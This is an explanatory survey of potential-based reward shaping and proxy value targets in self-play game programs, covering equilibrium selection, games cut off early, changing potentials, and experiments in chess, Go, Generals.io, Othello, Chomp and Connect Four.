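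Shaping can change which equilibrium learners reach even when it leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko trained two Q-learners on a small cooperative game. One player can choose a safe route that gives a reward of 9, or a risky one that gives 10 if both players then pick matching actions and −10 if they do not. In 100 runs without shaping, the learners settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, and the learners took the safe route instead. Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game. When Devlin and Kudenko rewarded mismatching in a form that was not potential-based, the learners settled on the outcome worth −10, which is not an equilibrium.

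Chess is less exposed to this problem because it is a two-player zero-sum game. As Lu and colleagues note, all equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoff. If shaping steers a self-play program to a different equilibrium, its expected result against perfect play is therefore no worse. The choice of equilibrium can still matter against weaker opponents, since two policies that both draw against perfect play may differ in how often they beat a player who makes mistakes.

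In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) moved a learner from one equilibrium to another in small zero-sum games whose equilibria are fully known. This changed the learner's result against an optimal opponent by at most 0.0001 and mattered only against fixed opponents that did not play an equilibrium. Leal steered the learner with a reference policy rather than shaping, so the experiment supports the claim about equilibria but does not measure the effect of a material potential. The equilibrium theorems also do not show that self-play converges to an equilibrium, which depends on the learning algorithm.

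### Games cut off before the end

Training programs often stop a game after a fixed number of moves. If the program scores a stopped game as a draw but does not set the final position's potential to zero, the return includes γᴺΦ(s_N), where N is the number of plies played. Without discounting, a learner that is five pawns ahead on the calibrated scale receives 0.89 for an unfinished game, nearly as much as for a win. It could then earn a higher return by holding its lead until the cutoff than by taking a small risk to win.

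Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a game stops, even if the same position keeps its ordinary potential in games that continue. The learner then receives 0 for the stopped game, as for any draw. This restores the ranking under the rule that stopped games are draws, though that rule changes chess.

Alternatively, the program can treat the cutoff as a pause and add its own estimate of the remaining return. It should then keep the potential at the cutoff, because the shaped estimate is V(s) − Φ(s) and the Φ(s) left over from the shaping rewards cancels the −Φ(s).

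With enough discounting, a cutoff causes only a small error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, so a leftover potential was scaled down to about 4% of its size. They also point out that the cancellation holds for every sequence of states. It therefore applies to players who see only part of the board, as in Generals.io.

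### Potentials that change during training

A designer might want to update the piece values or the win-probability curve while the program learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each payment uses the potentials in force when the learner visited the two positions:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the learner reached s and s′. The intermediate potentials cancel as before, because each one is added in one shaping reward and subtracted in the next.

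Suppose the value of a knight rises from 3 to 3.2 pawns while the learner is a knight ahead. Without discounting, its shaping rewards so far add up to 3b. The reward for the next move should include the rise of 0.2b, because 3.2b will be subtracted at the end of the game. If the program instead uses the new values for the positions both before and after the move, it omits the rise, and the shaping rewards for the whole game add up to −0.2b instead of zero.

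Stored games can cause the same error. Bahrpeyma describes programs that keep the old potential for the position before a stored move but use a newer potential for the position after it, so the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is consistent, but the shaped rewards then change after each update. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes, because no choice of starting values can account for later changes.

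### What a finite learner reaches

The theorem compares policies but does not predict how quickly a learner will find a good one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, even though the optimal policies stay the same.

Shaping can fail even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko used the true value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where a Q-learner had to get from one corner to the opposite one. When its Q-values started at zero, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the best moves bring a reward of zero and all others bring less. A learner that starts at 1 finds every move worse than its initial estimate and has to try them all, while one that starts at −1 may keep repeating a poor move because it turned out better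 than the initial estimate. They recommend adding a constant to the potential of every position except the end states, which corrects the mismatch with the initial Q-values without changing how the potential ranks those positions.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters to a neural-network learner. Their agent saw only a small area around itself and had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. They trained it ten times under each condition. With a wide view and no shaping, its success rate, averaged over training, was 56%. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised that to 84%. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave 45%, but the drop from 56% could easily be due to chance. The straight-line potential also raised the share of early training games that ended in the lava from 23% to 53%.

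Those deaths follow from the rule that the final potential is zero. The potentials in this task were negative, so any ending, including death, brought a positive shaping reward. Over a whole game, the shaping rewards added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, but an agent at the start of training had not yet learned that. Something similar happens to a chess program that is far behind in material. On the calibrated scale, a side that is a queen down loses only 0.01 more when it is checkmated, because it has already received the rest of the penalty.

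On an easier task, with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops, while all ten unshaped runs succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at every step. They added a constant that turned this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

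These are small navigation tasks with one learner and no tree search, so the failure rates do not carry over to chess. Like straight-line distance, though, material measures progress while ignoring obstacles, such as an exposed king. Only experiments can show how much a material potential helps a self-play program, and the benefit can depend on when the designer stops training. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues found that shaped programs led early but that their lead shrank as training went on.

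## Training on material or score in place of the result

A material potential cancels out by the end of the game, so a program trained with one still learns to win. Two reports from January 2022 describe programs without that safeguard. Their value functions learned to predict material in chess, or points in Go, instead of the result, so the search maximized material or points. The chess program played better than an otherwise identical program trained on results, while the Go program ended up far weaker than a comparable one.

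### SigmaZero

SigmaZero is a small version of AlphaZero that Lothian and colleagues, seven students at Linköping University in Sweden, built as a course project. They first trained it on game results. It improved slowly, which they attributed to the credit assignment problem, so they trained another version on material. This version's value target for every position before the end of a game was the current material difference, counted with the conventional piece values and normalised. Training took 48 hours on 16 GPUs and produced about 100,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

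The two targets give the network very different tasks. Predicting the current material difference only requires counting the pieces on the board. That target is exact for each position but contains no information about what will happen next, so a position one move before checkmate has the same target as a harmless one with the same pieces. Any information about later moves has to come from the search, which normally ran 600 simulations per move and could detect a checkmate only if one of them reached it.

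The result version had much noisier labels. The students cut the search to 100 simulations on three-quarters of the moves to finish games faster, and left those moves out of the training data. The program kept only the latest 16,384 positions. A 120-ply game would supply about 30 positions, so the stored data would hold the results of only about 550 games at a time. The network trained on 131,072 samples, or eight per stored position, before the self-play programs received its new parameters. When so few results are repeated so often, a network can easily learn coincidences in particular games. The material version reused its data just as heavily, but its labels were correct for every position.

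### Six games against one player

Both versions lost every game against Stockfish, even at the weakest setting used, rated 1350. To compare them, one of the students, Justus Karlsson, who was rated about 800 on Chess.com, played three games against each. The material version won all three of its games, and the result version lost all three.

Six games are too few to rule out luck. If both programs had an even chance in every game, the material version would win all three of its games and the other would lose all three once in 64 attempts. A stricter calculation fixes the combined total at three wins. If the programs were equally strong, all three wins would then go to the material version one time in 20. For a player who wins three games out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 29% to 100%, which corresponds to any rating above about 650. For a player who loses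 all three, the interval corresponds to any rating below about 950, so the two ranges overlap. Each target also had only one training run, and another random start might have produced a better or worse program.

The moves are better evidence than the scores. The version trained on the result lost its queen within the first nine moves of every game. In one game, it moved its queen on move three to a square where a knight could take it, and in another it was checkmated by move 13.

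The material version benefited from Karlsson's blunders. In one game, Karlsson lost a bishop, a knight and the queen for a single pawn in the first eight moves, but the program did not give checkmate until move 42. Its other wins took 61 and 68 moves. Lothian and colleagues concluded that the program took material even when this hurt it later, and that it was poor at finding checkmates.

The program was lucky to win the 68-move game. According to the engine analysis printed with the moves, it was nearly nine pawns worse off after move 20, before Karlsson gave up both rooks for a bishop and a pawn. The program later lost its queen to a knight fork. The students describe it as exploiting every chance to win material, but when Karlsson left the white queen where a bishop could take it for nothing on move 31, the program moved its king instead.

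Training may explain little of the material version's better play. The same students wrote a conventional search program with fixed values for pieces and squares. They estimated its rating at around 1350, the lowest their method could give, and it beat everyone who challenged it at their presentation. A program can therefore beat casual players by searching and counting pieces, without any learning. Lothian and colleagues did not test SigmaZero's search with an exact material count in place of the trained value function, which would have shown how much the training added.

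A small team can train a chess program on game results, even though SigmaZero's result version failed. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-type program trained from random play on eight GPUs for 2.5 days. Its value target was the game result, softened for positions far from the end and mixed with a small share of the search's own estimate. Training took 480 GPU-hours, against 768 for SigmaZero, although the GPUs may differ in speed. Braun's program completed 3.25 million games and kept up to 20 million positions for training. Against Stockfish 13, it reached a rating of about 3250 with 100,000 simulations a move and about 1660 without search. SigmaZero probably needed a different target less than it needed more games and more varied data.

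### Leela Zero Score

In Go, the player with more points wins, so the score is a much closer proxy for the result than material is in chess. But many programmers believed that an AlphaZero-type program would play badly if it learned to predict the score difference. To test this belief, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, 2022) trained Leela Zero Score, a program for the 9×9 board. They used the code of Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero.

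The value function learned to predict the final difference in points. New networks still had to win games to replace old ones, so the result affected which networks generated the training data, but not what they learned to predict. Training ran for 1.4 million self-play games, 14 times as many as SigmaZero used.

For comparison, the researchers used SAI, a 9×9 program that came out of the same training pipeline but learned from wins and losses. Leela Zero Score played four versions of SAI with these results:

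| SAI version | Win rate of Leela Zero Score | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the four | 98.5% | +727 |
| Second weakest | 92.5% | +436 |
| Second strongest | 48% | −14 |
| Strongest of the four | 15.5% | −295 |

Training on the score taught Leela Zero Score to play Go well enough to beat two of the SAI versions easily. But SAI's training continued well beyond the version that Leela Zero Score could match.

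This didn't show on the program's own rating scale, where its 56th generation was rated 4720. A rough calibration against SAI put it at about 2950. Ratings based on matches within one training run tend to exaggerate progress, because a new network can beat its predecessor by exploiting faults that other opponents don't have. Some of the 1,770-point gap may also come from the two scales having different zero points. Either way, the 4720 rating can't be used to predict how the program would do against SAI.

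To measure the difference, Pasqualini and colleagues played 207 matches of 20 games between networks from the two programs. Leela Zero Score was weaker than SAI at every comparable stage of training, and the gap stayed at roughly 1,500 rating points after the first 200,000 training games. Enlarging the network at 900,000 games did not meaningfully improve it over the next 400,000, which suggests that longer training would not have closed the gap.

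By the Elo formula, a gap of 1,500 points means that Leela Zero Score would win about one game in 5,600. This figure is extrapolated from a chain of 4,140 games between networks closer in strength, because nobody could measure such a rare win directly. The precise odds are doubtful, but the games leave little doubt that SAI was much stronger.

It is less certain how much of the gap comes from the score target. The comparison involves one training run of each program. SAI's network also learned how the chance of winning changes when one side receives extra points, and some of its training games branched off from others. A version of SAI that differed only in its value target would have given a cleaner comparison.

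A strong human amateur studied Leela Zero Score's style and beat it 14–1 in a match. The program tended not to sacrifice stones, even when giving up a few points would have made a win more likely. In level positions, it took too many risks to gain points.

### Average points and chances of winning

A perfect player would not have these faults. Go, like chess, has no chance or hidden information, so best play by both sides from any position leads to one definite score. A player who always reached the best possible score would also win every game that could be won. In chess, however, even perfect play for material can miss a win.

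An actual program is unsure how the rest of the game will go, and its value function predicts an average. Suppose that the final margin roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both in points. The chance of winning is then

P(win) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of outcomes below a given number of standard deviations. A program trained on the score picks the line with the largest μ. A program trained on the result picks the line with the largest μ/σ, so it also takes the uncertainty into account.

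| Situation | Line of play | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Cautious | +3 | 2 | 93% |
| Ahead | Ambitious | +5 | 10 | 69% |
| Behind | Quiet | −3 | 2 | 7% |
| Behind | Complicated | −5 | 10 | 31% |

The program trained on the score chooses the worse line in both cases. It risks the game for two extra points when ahead, and accepts a narrow defeat when behind instead of complicating the position. It also tends to reject a sacrifice that makes the rest of the board safe, because the sacrifice lowers the average margin even though it reduces the uncertainty. A material bonus similarly leads a chess program to reject a sound queen sacrifice.

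Overreaching in level positions has the same cause. Suppose a solid move wins by half a point 80% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average of +0.3 points. A riskier move wins by 20 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +2 points. Training on the score favours the riskier move, which wins half as often.

Pasqualini and colleagues generalize this explanation. They show that in a game with chance, a player who wants only to win should prefer a more variable score when losing. They propose that Go is like a game of chance for a program that evaluates positions imperfectly, with its uncertainty about the position replacing the dice. A human expert's study of AlphaZero-like programs supported this proposal. A designer can reduce the problem by limiting how much extra points are worth, as Wu did in KataGo.

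### Score targets in other games

A larger set of experiments favoured the score. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, trained programs for nine board games with several kinds of final reward: the ordinary result, the final score, the difference in pieces, the length of the game or the number of moves available to each player. Each version trained for 48 hours, and Cohen-Solal repeated the experiment 48 times. The versions then played one another, searching only one move ahead.

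The table shows the average share of games each version won against versions trained on the other rewards. Each figure is based on at least 4,608 games and has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

| Game | Does the score or count decide the winner? | Trained on the result | Trained on the score or piece count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Yes | 49.8% | 70.6% |
| Surakarta | Yes | 33.5% | 68.9% |
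| Amazons | Closely related | 36.8% | 67.9% |
| Breakthrough | No | 39.0% | 48.5% |
| Lines of Action | No | 50.9% | 44.0% |

Training on material or score in place of the result led to large gains in Othello, Surakarta and Amazons. In Othello, the player with more pieces at the end wins. In Surakarta, the aim is to capture all the opponent's pieces. In Amazons, the last player able to move wins, and the score is the territory the winner has left.

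In the other two games, the piece count is a proxy like material in chess. A player wins Breakthrough by getting one piece across the board, and extra pieces help to attack and defend. Rewarding extra pieces improved play, but rewarding quick wins improved it much more, to 69.5%. In Lines of Action, a player wins by connecting all its pieces. Fewer pieces can make this easier, which probably explains why rewarding a larger number made play worse.

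Cohen-Solal's rewards, unlike SigmaZero's material target, apply only at the end of the game and always rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Under the piece-count reward, the winner receives its number of pieces minus its opponent's, or 1 if that is higher, and the loser receives the same difference from its own side, or −1 if that is lower. A player that wins with fewer pieces than its opponent therefore receives 1.

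Under this ranking, a program can still prefer a gamble to a certain win. An even chance of winning by six pieces or losing by one averages 2.5 pieces, more than a certain win by one. Cohen-Solal's search partly addresses this by recording which positions are proven wins and preferring them to unproven positions with higher estimates. SigmaZero's design has no comparable rule.

The gains may also come partly from a difference in the networks, since only those trained on the ordinary result limited their output with tanh. This difference cannot explain the whole pattern, because in Lines of Action the networks trained on piece count still did worse than those trained on the result.

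Using the score in place of the result can help even when a program does not learn. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two tree-search programs for Carcassonne, a game in which players score points by placing randomly drawn tiles to build a landscape. Both ran 400 simulations a move, but one valued each simulated game as a win, draw or loss, and the other used the difference in points. The second program won 48–2 when it moved second and 45–4, with one draw, when it moved first.

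Training on score can work better than training on the result, partly because a margin contains more information than a win or loss. Suppose that margins have a standard deviation of 20 points and that one move is 2 points better than another on average. In a level game, a program needs about 1.6 times as many simulated games to detect the difference from results as from margins. If it is already 40 points ahead, it needs about eight times as many, because it wins nearly every game with either move. Beginners' games are often one-sided, so a new learner may benefit most from margins. A search with only 400 simulations also has little information to work with, and in Carcassonne the benefit of the extra information evidently outweighed the risk of favouring points over winning.

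### Early learning and later strength

The SigmaZero and Leela Zero Score experiments differ in too many ways to establish that a proxy helps a weak learner and hinders a strong one, though their results seem to suggest it.

| | SigmaZero | Leela Zero Score |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Chess | 9×9 Go |
| Value target | Current material | Final difference in points |
| Does the proxy decide the winner? | No | Yes |
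| Self-play games | About 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| Compared with | The same program trained on results | SAI |
| Outcome | 3–0 against 0–3, with one human opponent | About 1,500 rating points weaker |

Training on material worked better than training on the score, even though only the score decides the winner, which suggests that a poor proxy was not the main danger. One possible reason is the amount of training. Lothian and colleagues stopped while both of their programs were still weak, so they could not see whether the one trained on the result would have overtaken the other.

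Leela Zero Score does not show an early benefit either. It was behind SAI from the start, and most of the gap opened during the first 200,000 games, when a helpful proxy should have put it ahead. After that, both programs improved at about the same rate until Leela Zero Score levelled off.

Cohen-Solal's results fit better with the idea that the score helps early in training. At two seconds a move, 48 hours allows at most 86,400 moves, or about 1,400 games of Othello. The program also learned from positions it searched but did not play, so it had more data than those games alone provided, but it was still at an early stage by the standards of AlphaZero-type training. Cohen-Solal did not train the same versions long enough to test whether the score's advantage would last.

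Braun's chess experiments give some evidence that material becomes a worse target relative to search as a program improves. Games that reached the length limit had no result, so Braun tested two substitute targets, the material difference divided by 39 and the value from a search of the position. Braun compared them by Brier score, an average squared error. At first material scored 0.491 and the search 0.444. Later in training, material's error had fallen to 0.388, but the search, using a better-trained network, had an error of 0.193, about half as large.

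Part of the material target's error comes from dividing the material difference by 39. A side that is a rook ahead gets a prediction of only 0.13, where 1 is a certain win, while the K = 4 curve gives 0.89. This underestimate matters more as players get better at winning with an extra rook. A calibrated material target might therefore have stayed competitive for longer, although it would still have measured only material. Braun dropped the material target, and the final program labels an unfinished game with the value from one last full search.

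## Experiments with material shaping in self-play

SigmaZero's network learned to predict material instead of the result, so its games do not show the effect of adding a material reward when the goal is still to win. A researcher can test this by training two programs to win that differ only in whether they also receive a material reward during the game. Straka and colleagues did this in Generals.io, and another group ran a similar comparison in Othello. Neither experiment used chess, and material was only one of seven parts of the potential function in the Othello experiment.

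### Material in Generals.io

Players of Generals.io compete on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells with mountains and neutral castles. A player's general and captured castles each produce one unit every second turn, and every 50 turns each ordinary cell the player owns produces one. On each turn, a player can move half the units on a cell, or all but one, to a neighbouring cell. If enemy units hold that cell, the two armies lose units one for one, and the larger army ends up with the cell.

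Unlike in chess, both players move at the same time, twice a second, so neither knows the other's move when choosing its own. Most of the board is also hidden, but a scoreboard shows both players' total land and army, so each can count most of the enemy's material without seeing it.

The programs described here choose each move directly from the network's output, without searching ahead. They learn by a policy-gradient method, which makes a move more likely if the game then went better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it went worse.

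### The 2025 comparison

The program in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* first spent three hours learning to copy human moves from 16,320 games that involved strong players. It then improved by self-play, and the best version trained for 36 hours on one GPU. During self-play, it received potential-based shaping rewards with the potential

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term is log(own count / enemy count) / log(R), where the constant R keeps the term between −1 and 1. Suppose R is 10, and a player has 60 cells against the enemy's 40, 120 units against 150, and two castles against one. The terms are 0.176 for land, −0.097 for army and 0.301 for castles. The potential is their weighted sum, 0.053 − 0.029 + 0.120, or about 0.14. The castle term is undefined when either side has no castles, so the code must handle that case separately.

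Unlike the material difference used in chess, the logarithm of a ratio favors the player who is ahead in an even trade. If a player with 200 units meets an enemy with 100 and each loses 50, the difference is still 100, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3 and the potential rises by about 0.05.

The castle term also offsets the loss of units spent on taking a castle. Suppose both players have 150 units, 50 cells and one castle, and one of them spends 45 units to take a second castle. The army term alone would lower that player's potential by about 0.05, but with the castle and the extra cell included, the potential rises by about 0.08.

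Without shaping, self-play quickly produced a program that spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players who defended well could hold it off. The shaped program built up material and took fewer risks. It won 71.9% (±2.1 percentage points) of 2,000 games against the unshaped program, equivalent to a lead of about 163 Elo points.

The shaped program's lead was much smaller when both played a third opponent, the program that only copied human moves. The shaped program won 73.6% of its games and the unshaped one won 68.8%, a difference of about 41 Elo points. The shaped program may have learned to defend against the kind of attack the unshaped one relied on, which would help it more in their direct games than against other opponents.

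Straka and Schmid compared only one program of each kind, so the margin of error accounts for chance in the games but not in training. They also do not say whether the potential falls to zero when the game ends. If it does not, the shaped program kept a bonus of up to 1 for its final material, as large as the reward for winning. Part of the improvement could then come from a change in the program's goal, which the shaping theorem does not cover.

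### Superhuman play without shaping

For their 2026 program, Straka and colleagues dropped the shaping reward, the human games and the pool of earlier opponents. The program started from random play, received only the result reward, and trained for seven days on four GPUs. Over the next two months on the public server, it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two strongest humans were 189–67 and 32–18.

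It also beat the shaped program from 2025 by 22 games to 1, losing only when its connection failed. A program rewarded only for the result can therefore get past the crude attacking play of 2025. The match does not show that shaping is harmful, because the new program also had a different kind of network and far more computation.

The program did need a curriculum, which starts the generals close together and moves them apart over five stages, to 17 to 28 cells in the last. Like a shaping reward, the curriculum addresses the shortage of early feedback, but it does so by making wins and losses frequent from the start, without assigning a value to land or army. The shaped runs in the 2026 experiment also used the curriculum, so the experiment measures what shaping adds to a curriculum and does not show whether shaping could replace one.

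### Eight matched training runs

To measure the effect of shaping, Straka and colleagues trained four programs on the result alone and four with a material potential. All eight used the same network design, settings and 18-by-18 boards. Each shaped run shared its random seed with an unshaped one. The new potential left out castles:

Φ = 0.3 × clip(log(a/a′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 × clip(log(l/l′) / log 1.3)

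Here a and l are the player's army and land, a′ and l′ are the enemy's, and "clip" limits each term to between −1 and 1. A player with 110 units against 100 and 60 cells against 50 has a potential of 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.27. The army term reaches its maximum of 0.3 at a 60% lead, and the land term reaches the same maximum at a 30% lead.

The discount factor was 1 and the potential was zero at the end of the game, so the shaping rewards cancelled out and the goal was still to win. The potential never exceeded 0.6, so the reward for the winning capture was always at least 0.4, which avoided giving a winning move a negative reward.

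Without a castle term, this potential drops at first when a player takes a castle. In the earlier example, using 45 of 150 units to take one lowers it by about 0.2. The castle needs about 90 turns to replace those units, and the program has to learn that taking it helps in the long run.

Each run trained on one GPU for 24 hours, or about 5,000 iterations, and then for another 24 hours. Straka and colleagues saved 104 versions during training and had each pair play 256 games.

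| Training iterations | Average lead of the shaped runs | Direct games won by the shaped runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (24 hours) | 149 Elo points | 75% |
| 10,000 (48 hours) | 93 Elo points | 65% |

The shaped runs were behind on average for the first 1,500 iterations. The curriculum may explain this. When the generals start a few cells apart, a direct attack can win within a few moves, and rewards for land and army are a distraction. From 2,500 to 6,000 iterations, every shaped run was ahead of the unshaped run with the same seed.

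By 10,000 iterations, two of the four pairs were nearly level, at +2 and −1 points, while in the other two the shaped run led by 152 and 219. With only four pairs and so much variation, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about −80 to +270 points. The early benefit is well supported, but the lead after 48 hours could be due to chance. If the average and spread stayed the same, Straka and colleagues would have needed about eight pairs for the interval to exclude zero.

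Filtering the training samples had an effect at least as large in the same study. Many samples come from positions where the game is already decided and the choice of move hardly matters. When Straka and colleagues trained only on the samples with the largest advantages, the programs ended 150 to 250 points higher after 24 hours, mostly because each iteration took less time. The superhuman program used this filter but the eight shaping runs did not, so the gain from shaping might be smaller in a program that already filters its samples.

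### Shaping the search in Othello

AlphaZero-type programs look ahead, so a designer can also use the potential inside the search. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, trained four versions of the program on Othello:

- ordinary AlphaZero;
- a version whose search favours moves that raise the potential;
- a version with an extra network output that learns to predict the potential;
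- a version with both changes.

Their potential is a weighted sum of seven features, of which only the difference in discs is material in the sense used here. The others are the number of legal moves, empty squares next to enemy discs, occupied corners, risky positions near empty corners, discs exposed to empty squares, and secure edges.

The second version changes the search at each leaf, the new position where a simulation stops. Ordinary AlphaZero takes the network's value v for that position. Boeckx and Neyt's search uses

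v′ = v + 0.15 × [γΦ(leaf) − Φ(parent)]

where the parent is the position one move earlier. The value output still learns from the game result. In the third version, the search is unchanged, but the loss includes the squared error of the predicted potential. The weight of this term fell from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 20 iterations, so that it influenced the network most at the start.

Boeckx and Neyt counted the training iterations each version needed to win 75% of its games against the Othello program Edax at level 30, which is superhuman. They switched off the search adjustment for these test games, so any benefit had to come from what the network had learned.

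The version with only the search adjustment learned slightly more slowly than ordinary AlphaZero. Adding only the prediction output helped a little, but not in every setting. The version with both changes consistently learned faster, though its advantage shrank as the number of simulations per move increased. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance.

Oddly, a change that slowed learning on its own helped in combination. This may be because the adjusted search scores moves using factors that the ordinary network cannot easily represent. A network also trained to predict the potential may learn those scores more easily. The study does not test this explanation, and it reports no repeated runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

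Counting iterations also ignores the time needed to compute seven features at every leaf. Level 30 was the highest level tested, so the results show how quickly each version reached it, but not which would eventually have become strongest.

### The guarantee and the leaf adjustment

Boeckx and Neyt wanted to speed up learning "while preserving optimality". Potential-based shaping preserves optimality when it changes the reward, but their adjustment changes the search instead, and the intermediate rewards no longer cancel. To see why, suppose that γ = 1, that the network outputs the true value V of every position, and that everything is measured from the point of view of the player choosing the move. The current position is the root of the search tree.

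| Method | Value given to a leaf | Effect on the choice of move |
|---|---|---|
| Add every payment along the line; the network learns shaped returns | V(leaf) − Φ(root) | None |
| Add every payment along the line; the network learns results | V(leaf) + Φ(leaf) − Φ(root) | Favours positions with high potential |
| Boeckx and Neyt's adjustment | V(leaf) + 0.15 × [Φ(leaf) − Φ(parent)] | Favours moves that raise the potential |

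In the first method, the network's shaped estimate cancels the leaf's potential, so the moves rank by V alone. Boeckx and Neyt's network learns to predict the game's result, so the added term does not cancel and still affects how the moves rank.

A small example shows that the guarantee fails. Suppose move A has a true value of 0.10 and leaves the potential unchanged, while move B has a true value of 0.05 and raises the potential by 0.5. A search that looks at each move once scores A at 0.10 and B at 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.125, so it chooses B, the worse move, even though the network made no error.

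Further search can correct this, because AlphaZero rates a move by the average of the leaf values below it. If the search follows a single line for n positions, the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving an average bonus of 0.15 × [Φ(last position) − Φ(root)] / n. If the potential stays 0.5 higher after move B, a second visit lowers B's average to 0.05 + 0.075/2 = 0.0875, which is below A's. Real searches branch, so the cancellation is only partial, and moves closer in value need more visits.

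The bias also enters training. The network learns its move probabilities from the search's visit counts, so they pick up some of the preference for high potential, which then influences the self-play games. It still learns its value output from the results of those games. Lowering the 0.15 to zero during training would turn the method back into ordinary AlphaZero, but Boeckx and Neyt reduced only the weight of the prediction output.

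When a planner looks only a few steps ahead, its shaped return includes the potential of the last position, the same leftover term as in a game cut off early. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this position depends on the policy, so the plan with the highest shaped return may not have the highest original return. But the leftover potential can still be useful as a stand-in for rewards beyond the planner's horizon.

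In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013), a simulated robot earned 10 points for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for sampling a bad one, and earned 10 for leaving the grid. It did not know which rocks were good. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it tended to leave at once for the certain 10 points. Adding a potential that favoured learning about the rocks before leaving made it stay and collect much more reward.

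All three potentials that Eck and colleagues tested helped at the shortest planning horizons, and none did significantly worse at longer ones. They could help only by changing which short plan looked best, so a potential that favoured the wrong positions could also mislead a short search.

### Exact hints in Chomp and Connect Four

A material potential is a rough hint about which positions are good. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested perfect hints in Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which a solver can find the best moves. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it with everything below and to the right of it. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

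Kong and colleagues' program adds a term to AlphaZero's loss that moves the network's move probabilities toward the solver's choices. The search, the self-play games and the value targets stay the same. They trained three programs of each kind, with 7,000 self-play games per program for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, and then checked every move in 60 games per version.

| Game | Best moves, ordinary AlphaZero | Best moves, with hints | Games without an error, ordinary | Games without an error, with hints |
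|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 board | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 board | 47.4% | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 | 0 |

Better feedback during training helped a lot in Chomp, but even perfect hints did not produce perfect play in Connect Four. Kong and colleagues point out that Connect Four has more positions where several moves look plausible and only a long continuation shows which is best.

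The program with hints had also learned some positions better than others. On the 10×11 Chomp board, it made no mistakes in full games, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. Ordinary AlphaZero found a best move in 14 of those positions.

The same study shows that game results can be misleading training labels. In Connect Four, ordinary AlphaZero was to move in 814 positions that were lost against best play. In 117 of them (14%), it went on to win because its opponent made a mistake, so training labeled a losing position as a win. Hints did not reliably reduce the share of mislabeled positions. With hints, it rose to 17% in Connect Four and from 3% to 14% on the smaller Chomp board, but fell from 4% to zero on the larger one.

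These results do not predict what hints based on material would do, because material can point to the wrong move. With this kind of loss, a wrong hint has a lasting effect. Let π be the search's move probabilities, q the hint and w the weight of the extra term. The network minimises the policy part of the loss by giving each move the probability

p = (π + wq) / (1 + w)

Suppose the search gives 90% to a winning sacrifice and 10% to a capture, while a material rule always recommends the capture. With w = 1, the network learns to give the sacrifice 45% and the capture 55%. More training does not remove this error while w stays fixed. The search can still find the sacrifice, but it starts with a higher probability on the capture. To remove the error, a designer would need to reduce w to zero as training proceeds.

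### Training time and search depth

In Generals.io the benefit of shaping shrank with more training, and in Othello it shrank with more search. The mathematics of the learning rule suggests why training has this effect. The Generals.io programs adjust their moves using the prediction error

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and V is the value function for the current policy. With shaping, the reward gains Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the value function should learn V − Φ. The error becomes

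δ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Because the potentials cancel, the shaped and unshaped programs adjust their moves in the same way once both value functions are accurate. Shaping makes a difference only while the value function is inaccurate, when the potential supplies information that the value function has not yet learned.

An inaccurate value function matters a great deal in a game this long. Straka and colleagues set λ, which controls how far back each prediction error counts, to 0.9, so the weight of an error falls to about a tenth after 22 turns. Their self-play games lasted about 730 turns, so the final result affects the training of early moves almost entirely through the value function. A shaping reward for gaining land, by contrast, arrives within a few turns of the move that caused the gain.

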